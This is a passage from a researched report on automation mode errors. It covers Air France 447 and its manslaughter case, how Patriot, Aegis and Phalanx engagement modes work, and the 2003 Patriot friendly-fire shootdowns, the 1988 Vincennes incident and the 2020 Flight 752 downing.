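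Both companies have blamed pilot error, and considerable evidence supports them. Nothing was wrong with the engines or control surfaces, the aircraft would have stayed close to its path if left alone, and the stall warning sounded for almost a minute without a nose-down response. For about half a minute before the captain returned, all three speed displays were correct. But "pilot error" does not explain why three trained pilots all failed to identify the stall, or why so many earlier crews had neglected the same procedure.

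Salmon, Walker and Stanton (2016), in *Pilot Error Versus Sociotechnical Systems Failure*, treat awareness as spread across people and equipment, and argue that the system of crew, cockpit and aircraft lost it, not the pilots alone. The investigators' findings support this. The angle of attack was available to the computers but not to the pilots. Neither pilot could easily see what the other was doing with his sidestick, so the left-hand pilot had trouble noticing the pull that was causing the climb. Because one can trace where each of these pieces of information stopped, the argument avoids the charge of circularity that Dekker and Hollnagel brought against "situation awareness". It explains less well why the left-hand pilot, who noticed the climb and asked for a descent, did not insist on it.

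Oliver, Calvard and Potočnik (2017) argue in *Cognition, Technology, and Organizational Limits* that airlines' automation and strict procedures make flying extremely safe but leave pilots with little experience of the conditions in which those defences fail. Flight 447's pilots fit this description. They had been monitoring a calm cruise when they suddenly had to fly the aircraft by hand, in a control law they had hardly practised at that altitude. The argument explains well why a crew might be vulnerable, but not why this flight differed from the thirteen others, whose pilots had worked under much the same conditions.

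### The criminal case

Air France and Airbus also faced charges of involuntary manslaughter. Air France was accused of not training its pilots for iced-up probes. According to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026), Airbus was accused of doing too little to warn airlines urgently about the probes and to ensure that crews were trained.

The courts have disagreed about whether such failings caused the crash. Magistrates dismissed the case in 2019 for insufficient evidence, and the families appealed. At the trial that followed, even the prosecutors called a conviction "impossible", according to Airways' *Air France, Airbus found guilty in AF447 crash*. The court acquitted Air France and Airbus in April 2023. It found that they had been negligent, but Jowhar's *Air France and Airbus acquitted by French court* quotes the judge as saying that "a probable causal link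 isn't sufficient".

The prosecutors then appealed, and in November 2025 they asked for convictions (Bir, 2026, *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash*). On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies and fined each the maximum of 225,000 euros. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that the court held them "solely and entirely responsible". The presiding judge said that the lower court had ignored the causal chain within which the pilots had acted.

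The ruling is not final, because both companies plan to appeal. Airbus' *AF447 Flight* (2026) announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court, arguing that the ruling contradicts the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' position at the first trial. It does not mention that the prosecutors later changed their position. Air France said it regretted the conviction. The main French pilots' union, SNPL, a civil party in the case, welcomed the ruling in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026).

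The appeal court's ruling means that the companies are legally responsible for the situation in which the pilots failed. This is compatible with the investigators' finding that the pilots' inputs caused the climb. The reported reasons for the ruling concern the probes, the warnings that Airbus and Air France had received, and the training of crews, not modes.

### How much mode confusion explains

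One way to judge how much mode confusion contributed is to imagine the flight without each mode problem. Suppose first that both pilots had fully understood alternate law. They would have had better reason to believe the stall warning and might have lowered the nose in time. But the startled pilot would probably still have pulled back on the stick and slowed the aircraft, and a pilot who thought he was flying too fast could still have disbelieved the warning.

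If the flight director had stayed off, the climb would still have begun, but the right-hand pilot would not have had a prominent cue to keep the nose up as the aircraft approached the stall, when pushing forward would still have worked. If mode confusion changed the outcome, it most likely did so at this point. That is plausible, and the BEA regarded some influence as likely, but it depends on a calculation of what the flight director displayed and a guess about where the pilot was looking.

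If the stall warning had sounded continuously, the captain would have had a clearer picture when he returned to the cockpit. But the aircraft was already falling by then, and only an exceptionally decisive crew that understood the situation might have saved it.

Flight 447 was certainly an automation surprise, since the autopilot handed over control without notice and for a reason the crew did not at first know. Mode confusion probably made the stall harder to avoid and recognise. But it explains the accident as a whole much less well than it explains those at Amsterdam and San Francisco, where the crews wrongly believed that the automation was controlling their speed. Flight 447's pilots knew that the autopilot and autothrust were off, but not that the aircraft had stalled.

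## How do the engagement modes of air-defence systems work?

The crew of an air-defence battery also supervises automation. The crew's most important setting is the engagement mode, which determines what the system does, up to and including firing, without a human command. If the crew does nothing about an approaching aircraft, the battery will let it pass in one mode and may shoot at it in another.

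### From detection to firing

The U.S. Army's (2020) field manual on air and missile defence sets out the steps of an engagement. A radar searches the sky and detects an object, and the system tracks it by recording its successive positions. Classification then establishes what the object is, for instance a cruise missile or a particular type of aircraft, and identification establishes whether it is friendly or hostile. These are separate steps because both sides may fly the same type of aircraft. Threat evaluation determines what the object is heading for and when it will arrive. The crew or the computer then assigns a launcher, fires, and checks whether to fire again.

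Computers detect and track objects in all three systems described below. The modes differ mainly in who decides whether an object is hostile and who gives the command to fire.

### Why some modes fire without a command

The main reason is time. As an illustration with round numbers, suppose a ballistic missile flies straight at a battery at 1,500 metres per second, and the radar first tracks it 60 kilometres away. It will arrive in

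60,000 ÷ 1,500 = 40 seconds.

The crew can't use all 40. Suppose the battery must hit the missile at least 15 kilometres out, with an interceptor that averages 1,000 metres per second. The missile reaches that point after 30 seconds and the interceptor needs 15 seconds to get there, so the interceptor has to leave the launcher within 15 seconds of the first track. In those 15 seconds, someone must notice the track, decide what it is, check the rules and give the order. If five missiles arrive together and one person decides on each in turn, that person has an average of three seconds for each.

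On the same assumptions, an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second would leave the crew 165 seconds, eleven times as long. The argument for automatic firing is therefore much stronger for ballistic missiles than for aircraft, but it still has some force for slower targets. A low-flying cruise missile may stay below the radar's horizon until it is close. If it appears at 20 kilometres and flies at 250 metres per second, it arrives in 80 seconds.

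Hawley (2017), a prominent critic of the way the US Army used automatic firing, still accepts the argument for using it against ballistic missiles. In *Patriot Wars*, he draws on more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist working on the Army's air-defence systems. He writes that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too short for a person to take a direct part in, and that a large simultaneous attack could overwhelm crews who tried.

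### Patriot

Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. According to the CSIS think-tank profile *Patriot*, a typical battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers, and 18 countries operate the system.

A Patriot crew sets identification to manual or automatic and, separately, engagement to semi-automatic or automatic. The system has no manual engagement mode, although people sometimes speak as if it did. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes what each mode does. In manual identification, the operator labels a track as friendly, unknown or hostile from its location, speed, electronic emissions and response to an identification signal. In automatic identification, the computer assigns the label from the same kinds of evidence.

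In semi-automatic engagement, the computer picks out threatening tracks and ranks them, but it doesn't fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic engagement, it fires at any track that meets its set criteria unless an operator stops it. Hawley adds that in both modes the operator can abort the missile in flight.

A crew can combine automatic identification with semi-automatic engagement. The operator then orders the shot, but the computer has already labelled the target hostile. This approval adds little unless the operator has the time and skill to check the label.

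An engineer at one of the main contractors told Hawley that the company had adapted the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. No friendly aircraft fly at that height, so Safeguard could hardly have hit one by mistake. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft do fly and tracks are more often ambiguous. Early studies in which Hawley took part suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use the mode.

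Upgrades that began in 1988 allowed Patriot to attack short-range ballistic missiles, which it did in the 1991 Gulf War. By 2002, Army guidance had made automatic engagement the default, according to Kahn and colleagues. Crews can set the automatic mode specifically for ballistic missiles, so "automatic" alone does not fully describe what a battery will do.

Hawley's main complaint is that the mode is nearly all-or-nothing. Once it is on, operators have few chances to influence the computer's decisions short of stopping an engagement.

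### Aegis

Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard system, offers finer settings. Its crews control the automation through doctrine statements, which are prewritten rules for how the computer handles any track that meets certain conditions. An invented example is a rule to engage any track that is within 20 nautical miles, is closing at more than 600 knots and has not answered an identification signal.

Kahn and colleagues describe several kinds of doctrine. The crew can activate the ones that deal with identification singly or together:

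- IFF doctrine automatically sends an identification signal to aircraft within a chosen area.
- Identification doctrine labels tracks as friendly, unknown or hostile.
- Drop-track doctrine removes tracks from the display if they look like false ones, such as echoes from weather.

Two more modes deal with firing. Under Auto SM, named after the Navy's Standard Missile, the system finds threatening targets and notifies the crew, who must order the engagement. Under Auto-Special, it fires by itself unless someone stops it. These modes correspond closely to Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes.

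An Aegis crew has more control than a Patriot crew but also more to keep track of. Patriot's two identification modes and two engagement modes make four combinations. Aegis has three identification doctrines that can each be on or off, which makes eight combinations, and the choice of Auto SM, Auto-Special or neither brings the total to 24, not counting the distances and speeds the crew can set. A sailor who comes on watch needs to know which statements are active and what their limits are, because the name of a mode doesn't show this. A badly written drop-track rule could also take a real aircraft off the screen.

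The public information about Aegis is old. Kahn and colleagues relied on a 1991 Navy training manual and a 2003 thesis for Aegis, and on a 1987 manual for the Patriot modes, so current systems may differ in detail.

### Phalanx

The Phalanx is a 20-millimetre gun that navies mount on ships to shoot down missiles that have got past the other defences. It carries its own radars, and in automatic mode it can carry out every step from search to firing without an operator. Alternatively, an operator can keep the decision to fire. If, for example, a missile is 1.5 kilometres away and approaching at 300 metres per second, the operator has five seconds before it reaches the ship.

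The U.S. Army uses a land-based version against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Under its doctrine, these engagements cannot wait for permission from up the chain of command and are delegated to the lowest level. To protect friendly aircraft, the Army relies on early warning and on an airspace plan made in advance. Much of the human control over such a gun therefore happens hours earlier, when planners decide where aircraft may fly and when the gun may be active.

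### Settings that combine with the mode

An engagement mode does not determine by itself whether a missile will leave the launcher. Commanders also set a weapons control status, which says what a unit may fire at:

- Weapons hold: only in self-defence or on an order from higher authority.
- Weapons tight: only at targets identified as hostile. This is the normal status.
- Weapons free: at any target not positively identified as friendly.

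The weapons control status determines what a unit is permitted to attack, and the mode determines how the system is operated, so either can change without the other. A unit may attack unknown aircraft under weapons free but not under weapons tight. Commanders can also apply a status to one volume of airspace or one type of target, so a battery might be under weapons free for ballistic missiles and weapons hold for aircraft at the same time. The crew must then make sure the computer's settings comply with both.

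The terms are easy to confuse. "Weapons hold" is a status, whereas "hold fire" is an emergency order to stop firing and, if possible, to keep missiles already in flight from hitting. "Cease fire" also stops the firing sequence, but missiles in flight may continue. "Engage hold", an order used with Patriot and the longer-range THAAD system, prevents automatic engagement of one target but, unlike "hold fire", does not affect missiles in flight.

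Launcher readiness is another setting. With its launchers on standby, Patriot can stay in automatic mode and track targets but cannot fire. The following table combines launcher readiness with the engagement mode, for a target that is within range and that Patriot has classed as a threat, when the rules permit firing.

| What the operator does | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
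| Nothing, with launchers ready | Patriot does not fire | Patriot fires |
| Nothing, with launchers on standby | Patriot does not fire | Patriot does not fire |
| Switches launchers from standby to ready | Patriot waits for authorisation | The first available launcher fires |
| Orders "engage hold", with launchers ready | Patriot was already waiting | Patriot does not fire at that target |

While the launchers are on standby, the two modes produce the same result, so the battery's behaviour doesn't remind the crew which mode it is in. If it is in automatic mode, an operator who brings the launchers to ready only as a precaution will trigger a missile launch. According to Hawley, this happened in the second of the 2003 shootdowns in Iraq.

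All of these settings depend on controls that people can operate reliably, and Patriot's early controls were poor. *Machine Failing*, an article on software in military accidents, quotes Hawley's recollection of an interface he had tested with users: "An insect could land on it even and change the settings." He said the Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent so much money on it.

### The link to a higher command post

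A Patriot battery normally works under a battalion headquarters, which coordinates several batteries and works under whichever commander holds the authority to approve engagements. Army doctrine describes three arrangements. Under centralised control, the battery must ask permission for each engagement. Under decentralised control, the higher post watches and steps in only when it sees a problem, such as two batteries about to fire at the same target or one about to fire at a friendly aircraft. Autonomous operation begins when the battery has lost all voice, data link and text communication with its headquarters. The battery's commander then decides alone, under the rules and weapons control status already in force.

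Losing the link to headquarters is something like an indirect mode change. Nobody orders it, but the same decision now has a different effect because no one above can correct it. The engagement mode stays as it was, so a battery in automatic mode that relied on headquarters to catch mistakes will go on firing automatically, with one check fewer, until the crew changes the setting.

Keeping authority higher up can also leave too little time to fire. After the 2003 shootdowns, the US Air Force, which had operational control over Patriot, took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley reported in 2017 that the Air Force still had to authorise any Patriot shot, and pointed out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for this. In the illustration above, the request and the reply would have to fit into 15 seconds along with everything else.

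### How a friendly aircraft can fail to answer

In identification friend or foe (IFF), equipment at the battery or on the ship sends a coded radio signal, and a transponder on the aircraft automatically returns a coded reply. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because IFF can identify only friendly aircraft.

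A friendly aircraft can fail to answer an IFF query for ordinary reasons. Its transponder may have failed, lost power or been left off. Someone may have loaded the wrong code for the day, in the aircraft or on the ground. The aircraft's body may block the signal during a turn, or the interrogator, which sends the query, may be faulty. In 2018 the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, said the purposes of Patriot's latest software included better identification, with work on the interrogator for Mode 5, a newer encrypted form of IFF.

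An aircraft's silence is weaker evidence that it is hostile when few of the aircraft flying are enemy ones. Suppose friendly aircraft make 1,000 flights past a battery and 1% fail to answer, while ten enemy aircraft also pass and none answers. The crew will see 20 silent aircraft, half of them friendly. If no enemy aircraft fly, all the silent aircraft will be friendly.

Crews therefore look for other evidence, such as whether an aircraft is keeping to an agreed route, height and time. But Army doctrine gives the lack of a proper friendly code as one possible ground for declaring an aircraft hostile. If commanders use that criterion alone, weapons tight protects a silent friendly aircraft little more than weapons free does. The 1991 Navy manual that Kahn and colleagues cite warned that IFF equipment might well be malfunctioning and advised getting as many aircraft as possible to check a silent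 contact. If time was short, however, crews were to assume it was an enemy.

Ballistic missiles carry no transponder, so crews do not expect an answer from them. The Army's rules rely on their distinctive flight path instead and generally treat them as hostile. Once a system has classified a track as a ballistic missile, identification is unlikely to catch a mistake, and a working transponder may not protect a nearby friendly aircraft if the classification is wrong.

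## What happened in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003?

During the first two weeks of the Iraq war, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. A missile hit a British Tornado on its way back to Kuwait on 23 March, and on 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala. Between the two shootdowns, a US F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar, but nobody died.

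The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee whose task force reviewed Patriot's performance in the war, reported that the batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. In both shootdowns the display showed a missile, so neither crew thought it was firing at an Iraqi aircraft.

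The batteries did their main job well. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending. The task force counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles harmed coalition forces.

### The British Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force Board of Inquiry, whose evidence included the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and US witnesses. The Tornado was one of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. At 2:48 a.m. local time, just after the pilot had begun his descent, a Patriot missile struck the aircraft at about 18,000 feet, killing him and the navigator instantly.

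The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the approximate timeline in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), the battery detected the Tornado as it returned to Kuwaiti airspace, but the computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile only after it began to descend. The crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. The system sent an IFF query and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

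*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense' (2004)* reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British Board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but considered the rules too weak to protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had labelled as a missile.

Patriot's computer classifies a target as an anti-radiation missile by its flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The Board thought the criteria should have been based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. It also thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed if the crew had waited.

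The Board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault the crew did not know about, most likely a power supply failure that the cockpit might not have shown. Ground crew had tested the equipment before engine start, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but there is no firm evidence that the transponder answered any query during the mission. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, was working, but the battery did not have the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used. (IFF modes are types of query and are unrelated to engagement modes.) The Mode 1 codes would have helped only if the transponder could still answer in that mode.

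The battery had few other ways to check whether an aircraft was friendly. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The Board thought a crew with that picture would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose transponder was not working.

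*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) counts three independent failures here: the computer's identification, the IFF, and the operator who approved the shot. They were not fully independent, because the missing IFF reply was one of the grounds for the computer's classification. The Board found that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. The operator then relied on the same symbol and the same missing reply, so one failed power supply may have defeated all three checks.

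Accounts of the engagement mode differ. According to Scharre, a person had to approve each shot, as in Patriot's semi-automatic mode. But the Defense Science Board called the operating protocol "largely automatic", and Hawley writes that the batteries remained in automatic mode after the Tornado's loss, which implies they were already in it. Both descriptions could be right if the battery was in automatic mode only for ballistic missiles. The British summary doesn't name the mode, but it describes the crew as deciding and launching, which fits semi-automatic better.

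The British summary describes the battery as operating autonomously, which FlightGlobal reported as "autonomous mode". The Board meant that the battery was working largely on its own, though the phrase is easy to misread as automatic firing. The crew fired intentionally at a target they had misidentified, and none of these accounts suggests that they were mistaken about their mode.

### The F-16

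*Machine Failing* dates the F-16 incident to two days after the Tornado's loss. A Patriot radar locked on to the F-16, and the pilot, believing an enemy missile battery was tracking him, fired at the radar and destroyed it. The Defense Science Board lists this as a third case of fratricide but does not give the battery's mode or the computer's classification of the aircraft.

This time the pilot misidentified his target, though he had reason to be wary of Patriot. *Machine Failing* reports that pilots already feared flying near the batteries because the radars locked on to them so often.

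### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, the batteries put their launchers on standby but stayed in automatic mode. According to Hawley, commanders apparently wanted a second look before the system could fire.

By then the crews also knew that their displays could show missiles that did not exist. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) is the account of a television reporter embedded with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait before the invasion. False missile tracks appeared repeatedly, and soldiers told him they had never seen anything like them. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, threw open the door of the operations centre shouting "Don't shoot!", and soldiers said they had come close to shooting down a Navy F-18. The battalion's commander demanded an explanation from a company representative, who could not reproduce the problem for training.

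A Patriot battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks before the invasion. According to an Army lessons-learned report, nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait about them. *Machine Failing* attributes such tracks to radars operating close together and following the same aircraft, so that their pulses produced the trajectory of a nonexistent missile.

Just after midnight on 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. According to Central Command's summary of its investigation, described in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery identified an F/A-18 as an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's command post, which also designated it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front detected the jet and concluded that it was a missile headed for the battery and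 the troops it was defending. Each unit's report made the others more confident that the jet was a missile.

The second battery seems to be the one that Riggs calls Echo Battery. He had left it by then and relied on unnamed sources, who told him that the symbol looked highly credible and unlike any earlier false track. It indicated that several batteries were tracking the supposed missile, and the display showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact at Echo's position. Within seconds, two missiles left the launchers. The crews saw the target disappear and celebrated. The target was a plane flown by Lieutenant Nathan White, who was 30.

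If *Machine Failing* is right about the cause, the agreement between the batteries was much weaker evidence of a real missile than it seemed, because radars that together produce a false track will all report it.

### Did the missiles leave because of a mode error?

The accounts conflict on what the track was and on what the command post ordered.

| Account | What the operators were tracking | What the command post ordered |
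|---|---|---|
| Central Command's summary, as reported by The Washington Post | The F/A-18, mistaken for a missile | The launch of two missiles |
| Riggs | The F/A-18, displayed as a missile | Echo Battery to bring its launchers up to operate, which led to an automated launch |
| Hawley | A false track with no missile behind it | "Bring your launchers to ready", which led to an automatic launch |

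The accounts of the track may differ less than they seem to. If radars following the F/A-18 produced the false track, the operators were both seeing a missile that did not exist and misreading a real aircraft. In Hawley's account, the interceptor turned on its own seeker near the expected target, found no missile, and homed in on the F/A-18. Scharre, whose account draws on correspondence with Hawley, adds that Army investigators still could not say for certain why it homed in on the aircraft.

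The disagreement over the order matters more because it determines whether there was a mode error. Hawley says the order came from the tactical director, the officer running the air battle from the battalion's command post, who only wanted to be prepared. The batteries below him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and he either did not know or forgot, under pressure, that readying a launcher in that mode would fire it. His order would have been a sensible precaution in semi-automatic mode.

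On that account, it was a mode error in exactly the sense used for cockpits, whether he had never learned the mode or had forgotten it, as Degani forgot his cruise control. This holds even though one person gave the order and others carried it out.

The evidence for the mechanism is fairly good. Riggs reported it from Army sources thirteen years before Hawley's paper appeared, though the two men may have heard it from some of the same people. Scharre gives the same account, but it isn't independent support because Hawley is one of his sources.

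The officer's intention is less certain, because Riggs doesn't mention it. Hawley states as fact that the officer did not mean to fire, but doesn't quote him. Hawley was in a good position to know, having assessed the shootdowns for the Army and discussed the findings with the senior officer who had led its inquiry. But an officer under investigation for killing a friendly pilot would have had a reason to say so whether or not it was true.

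Central Command's summary, which says the command post ordered a launch, is the main evidence against a mode error. If the order was deliberate, the only mistake was about the target. But the summary may have simplified events, and the command post may have given a different order that led to a launch. Hawley reports that an Army board wanted to reprimand the tactical director for failing to stop the engagement once the missile was in the air. This slightly supports his version, because the charge fits an unintended launch better than a deliberate one. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and the board was judging in hindsight. Central Command later said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

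Recorded data might have settled the question, but according to Riggs none of the battalion's data recorders was working. A mode error is the most likely explanation for why the missiles launched when they did, but it is less firmly established than the mode error at San Francisco, where investigators had both a recording and the pilot's account.

The standby arrangement, a safeguard introduced only about ten days earlier, made such an error easy. It made the last human decision before a launch whether to ready the launchers, which sounds like preparation, rather than whether to shoot at a particular target. Like the first repair to Rushby's model of the MD-88 autopilot, the fix created a new problem.

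It is harder to say whether the F/A-18 would have survived without the mode error. Operators could press a tab to see more data on a track, including whether it was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. Riggs writes that Echo Battery's missiles launched before anyone could check. About 100 miles further south, the crew of Alpha Battery saw the label on the other F/A-18's track change from unknown target to ballistic missile. They had orders to launch, but their officers waited to examine the flight data and did not fire.

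Alpha Battery was further to the rear, so it had more time. Echo's crew thought a missile was seconds from hitting them, and the command post agreed. If Patriot had waited for their authorisation, they might well have given it. The mode error removed the last opportunity to check, but Echo's crew might not have used it.

The following day, Echo's display showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once while the battery was out of contact with the command post. The battery had the authority to fire, but this time its officers held back because they no longer trusted the system. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft.

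### What the inquiries criticised

Most of the criticism concerned how Patriot and its crews identified targets. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly". Many training exercises had already shown this, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The links between Patriot, Aegis ships and radar aircraft, and the means of matching one system's tracks with another's, were "simply not there", though officials tended to assume that these systems routinely shared data. A battery could be very isolated, and in some cases even its connection to its own battalion was weak.

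Riggs found that nobody had told the aircrews Patriot displays were showing friendly aircraft as missiles. White's father said the only warning the Navy pilots received was news of the Tornado shootdown. White had written home about "steering clear of the Patriot batteries."

The task force thought Patriot's automation would have been needed against heavy missile attacks but did not suit this war. In 30 days there were nine ballistic missile engagements and some 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,500 flights per engagement. With about 60 batteries deployed, there were possibly millions of occasions when a Patriot radar could observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure was likely to occur.

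How badly Patriot performed depends on the rate used. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, so the risk to any single flight was small. But Patriot fired on eleven targets, and two of them, or 18%, were friendly. According to Scharre, Army investigators called that rate unacceptable.

An operator looking at a missile symbol also needs to know how often such symbols are real. Riggs writes of hundreds of false missile tracks. If there were only 200, and the displays also showed the nine real missiles, 9 of the 209 symbols, or about 4%, would have been real. This overstates the difficulty, because crews could recognise some false tracks, but it shows that a symbol alone was weak evidence of a real missile.

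The inquiries agree that the Army had taught Patriot crews to trust the system. The British Board wrote that crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats rather than Iraqi ones, and did not concentrate on spotting false alarms. The Defense Science Board found that operators learned to trust the software. Scharre quotes an internal Army investigation that criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question", and Hawley says the Army's board also faulted training for favouring "rote drills" over critical thinking. This agreement is somewhat less convincing than it looks, because the British and US investigators shared their evidence and the Defense Science Board heard briefings from people involved in the military's own inquiries.

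Hawley traced the shootdowns to older problems in the Army. In 2004 the general commanding the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic," and the Army Research Laboratory, where Hawley worked, studied the question. He concluded that the Army had trusted the system naively, had not prepared crews to oversee it, and had never accepted that supervising an automated battery is a different job from operating one by hand. He had heard of near misses with friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War. After that war, the Army reduced its crews' experience and training.

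He had a personal stake in this conclusion. In 1992 he had written an unpublished paper that applied existing research on automation to air defence, and he had unsuccessfully urged caution about the automatic mode. By his account, a member of the Army's investigating team who read the paper after the war said it had predicted everything. Still, the other inquiries support his main points about trust and training.

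Hawley blames inadequate training, but he also holds that people are very poor at supervisory control, and that it is often unreasonable to expect them to do it reliably on a complex system. This weakens his argument, and he admits he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for this work. If he is right about people's limits, better training would have lowered the risk of the shootdowns by an unknown amount, and part of the fault lies in giving the crews the job at all. *Machine Failing* reports that the laboratory's project, which set out to examine operators' alertness, ended with a warning against blaming them too much. It also reports that Hawley and his colleague Anna Mares traced the operators' errors to decisions made years earlier by designers, testers, trainers and commanders.

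Scharre sees the shootdowns as "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that complex, fast-acting systems will eventually produce because their parts interact in unforeseen ways. *Machine Failing* objects that Patriot's troubles with IFF were well known, but concedes that the false tracks in the F/A-18 case fit Perrow's theory better. Even that concession seems too generous, because although the designers may not have been able to foresee the false tracks, a battery in Jordan had encountered them before the invasion, and crews in Kuwait were reporting them up the chain of command weeks before White died.

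Kahn and colleagues describe the Patriot case as one of automation bias that the Army's training and procedures had built in. That description fits the Tornado case poorly, because the Patriot crew had almost no contrary evidence to ignore. The lack of an IFF response was consistent with the symbol, and they had no wider air picture to contradict it. They could have waited, but their training and the rules required them to shoot. Automation bias fits the F/A-18 case better, since weeks of false tracks had given everyone a reason to doubt the display. Even in that case, two batteries and a command post all appeared to confirm what the display showed.

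### Errors about the mode and errors about the target

Among the failures that investigators and researchers describe, only the order to ready the launchers concerns the system's mode. The others involved identifying the target: loose classification criteria, a silent transponder, missing codes, weak links and the habit of believing the symbol.

Knowing the engagement mode would not have prevented the Tornado shootdown, because the Patriot crew intended to fire. The F/A-18 shootdown probably involved both a mode error and a false missile track, but the false track mattered more. Without it, the tactical director would have had no reason to ready the launchers, and readying them would not have fired anything. The false track might have led to a launch even without the mode error.

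Training is the one factor that bears on both failures. A crew drilled in fixed sequences gets little practice in doubting the system's labels or in working out what an order will do under an arrangement that commanders introduced a few days earlier. These are separate gaps in training, though Hawley treats them as one failure of expertise. A crew taught to question every missile symbol could still have been unaware that "ready" now meant "fire".

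## Does the cockpit research explain air-defence accidents?

The cockpit research partly explains air-defence accidents. In those that official inquiries have described in detail, crews had usually lost track of something about their own equipment, much as pilots do, but they were rarely confused about the engagement mode. The Patriot shootdown of an F/A-18 in 2003 probably involved a mode error. In the other cases, the crew deliberately fired at an aircraft they had misidentified.

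An air-defence crew can face mode, identity and data errors at the same time. In a mode error, the crew misunderstands a setting that determines what the system will do. In an identity error, they mistake one kind of object for another. In a data error, a reading is false, missing or belongs to a different object.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on its way from Bandar Abbas to Dubai and killed all 290 people on board. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history written for the US Navy, the ship was in a gun battle with Iranian speedboats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from an airport that the Iranian military also used.

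The airliner's transponder was sending a civilian IFF reply. An operator on the Vincennes also picked up a military reply and reported an F-14 fighter. Cox thinks the military reply most likely came from an F-14 on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) includes a possible explanation. The operator queried an aircraft by placing a range gate over it, which limited the distances from which the equipment accepted replies. The gate did not follow the aircraft, so if he left it over the airport while the airliner flew away, he could get a reply from another aircraft there and mistake it for the airliner's.

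The position of the gate determined what the operator's next query would do, so in cockpit terms this would be close to a mode error, though unrelated to the engagement mode. The investigators could establish only that this error was possible.

The crew also got the altitude wrong. They reported it correctly to the captain, Will Rogers, until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. Then a crew member reported that it was descending, and 20 to 30 seconds later Rogers decided to fire. The aircraft was actually climbing, and was above 13,000 feet.

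Cox's explanation involves track numbers, the labels that the computer assigns to contacts. The Vincennes had been tracking the airliner as 4474, and a nearby frigate, USS Sides, as 4131. Aegis matched the two tracks, kept the frigate's number and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet that was descending towards its carrier. When Rogers asked about 4474, he got accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner. Cox presents this as fact, but the official investigators could not reconcile the crew's reports with the recorded data. *The Vicennes incident*, a paper based on that data, treats the swap as "one possible explanation". Someone may instead have read out the falling distance to the aircraft as its altitude.

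The captain of the Sides, David Carlson, had also heard that the contact was an F-14. He had his crew point their missile radar at it, which should have made a fighter pilot react, but the aircraft did not respond. It was not giving off a fighter's radar signals, and it was climbing steadily. Carlson concluded that it was an airliner. He did not tell the Vincennes because he assumed that its Aegis system gave its crew a better picture than he had.

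### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, 2020

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq hours earlier and was expecting retaliation. Iran's civil aviation authority stated in its final report in 2021 that the crew had moved their launcher and failed to realign its heading, which left its bearings wrong by 107 degrees. The airliner therefore appeared to be coming from a different direction. The operator could not reach his command centre and fired without the permission he needed.

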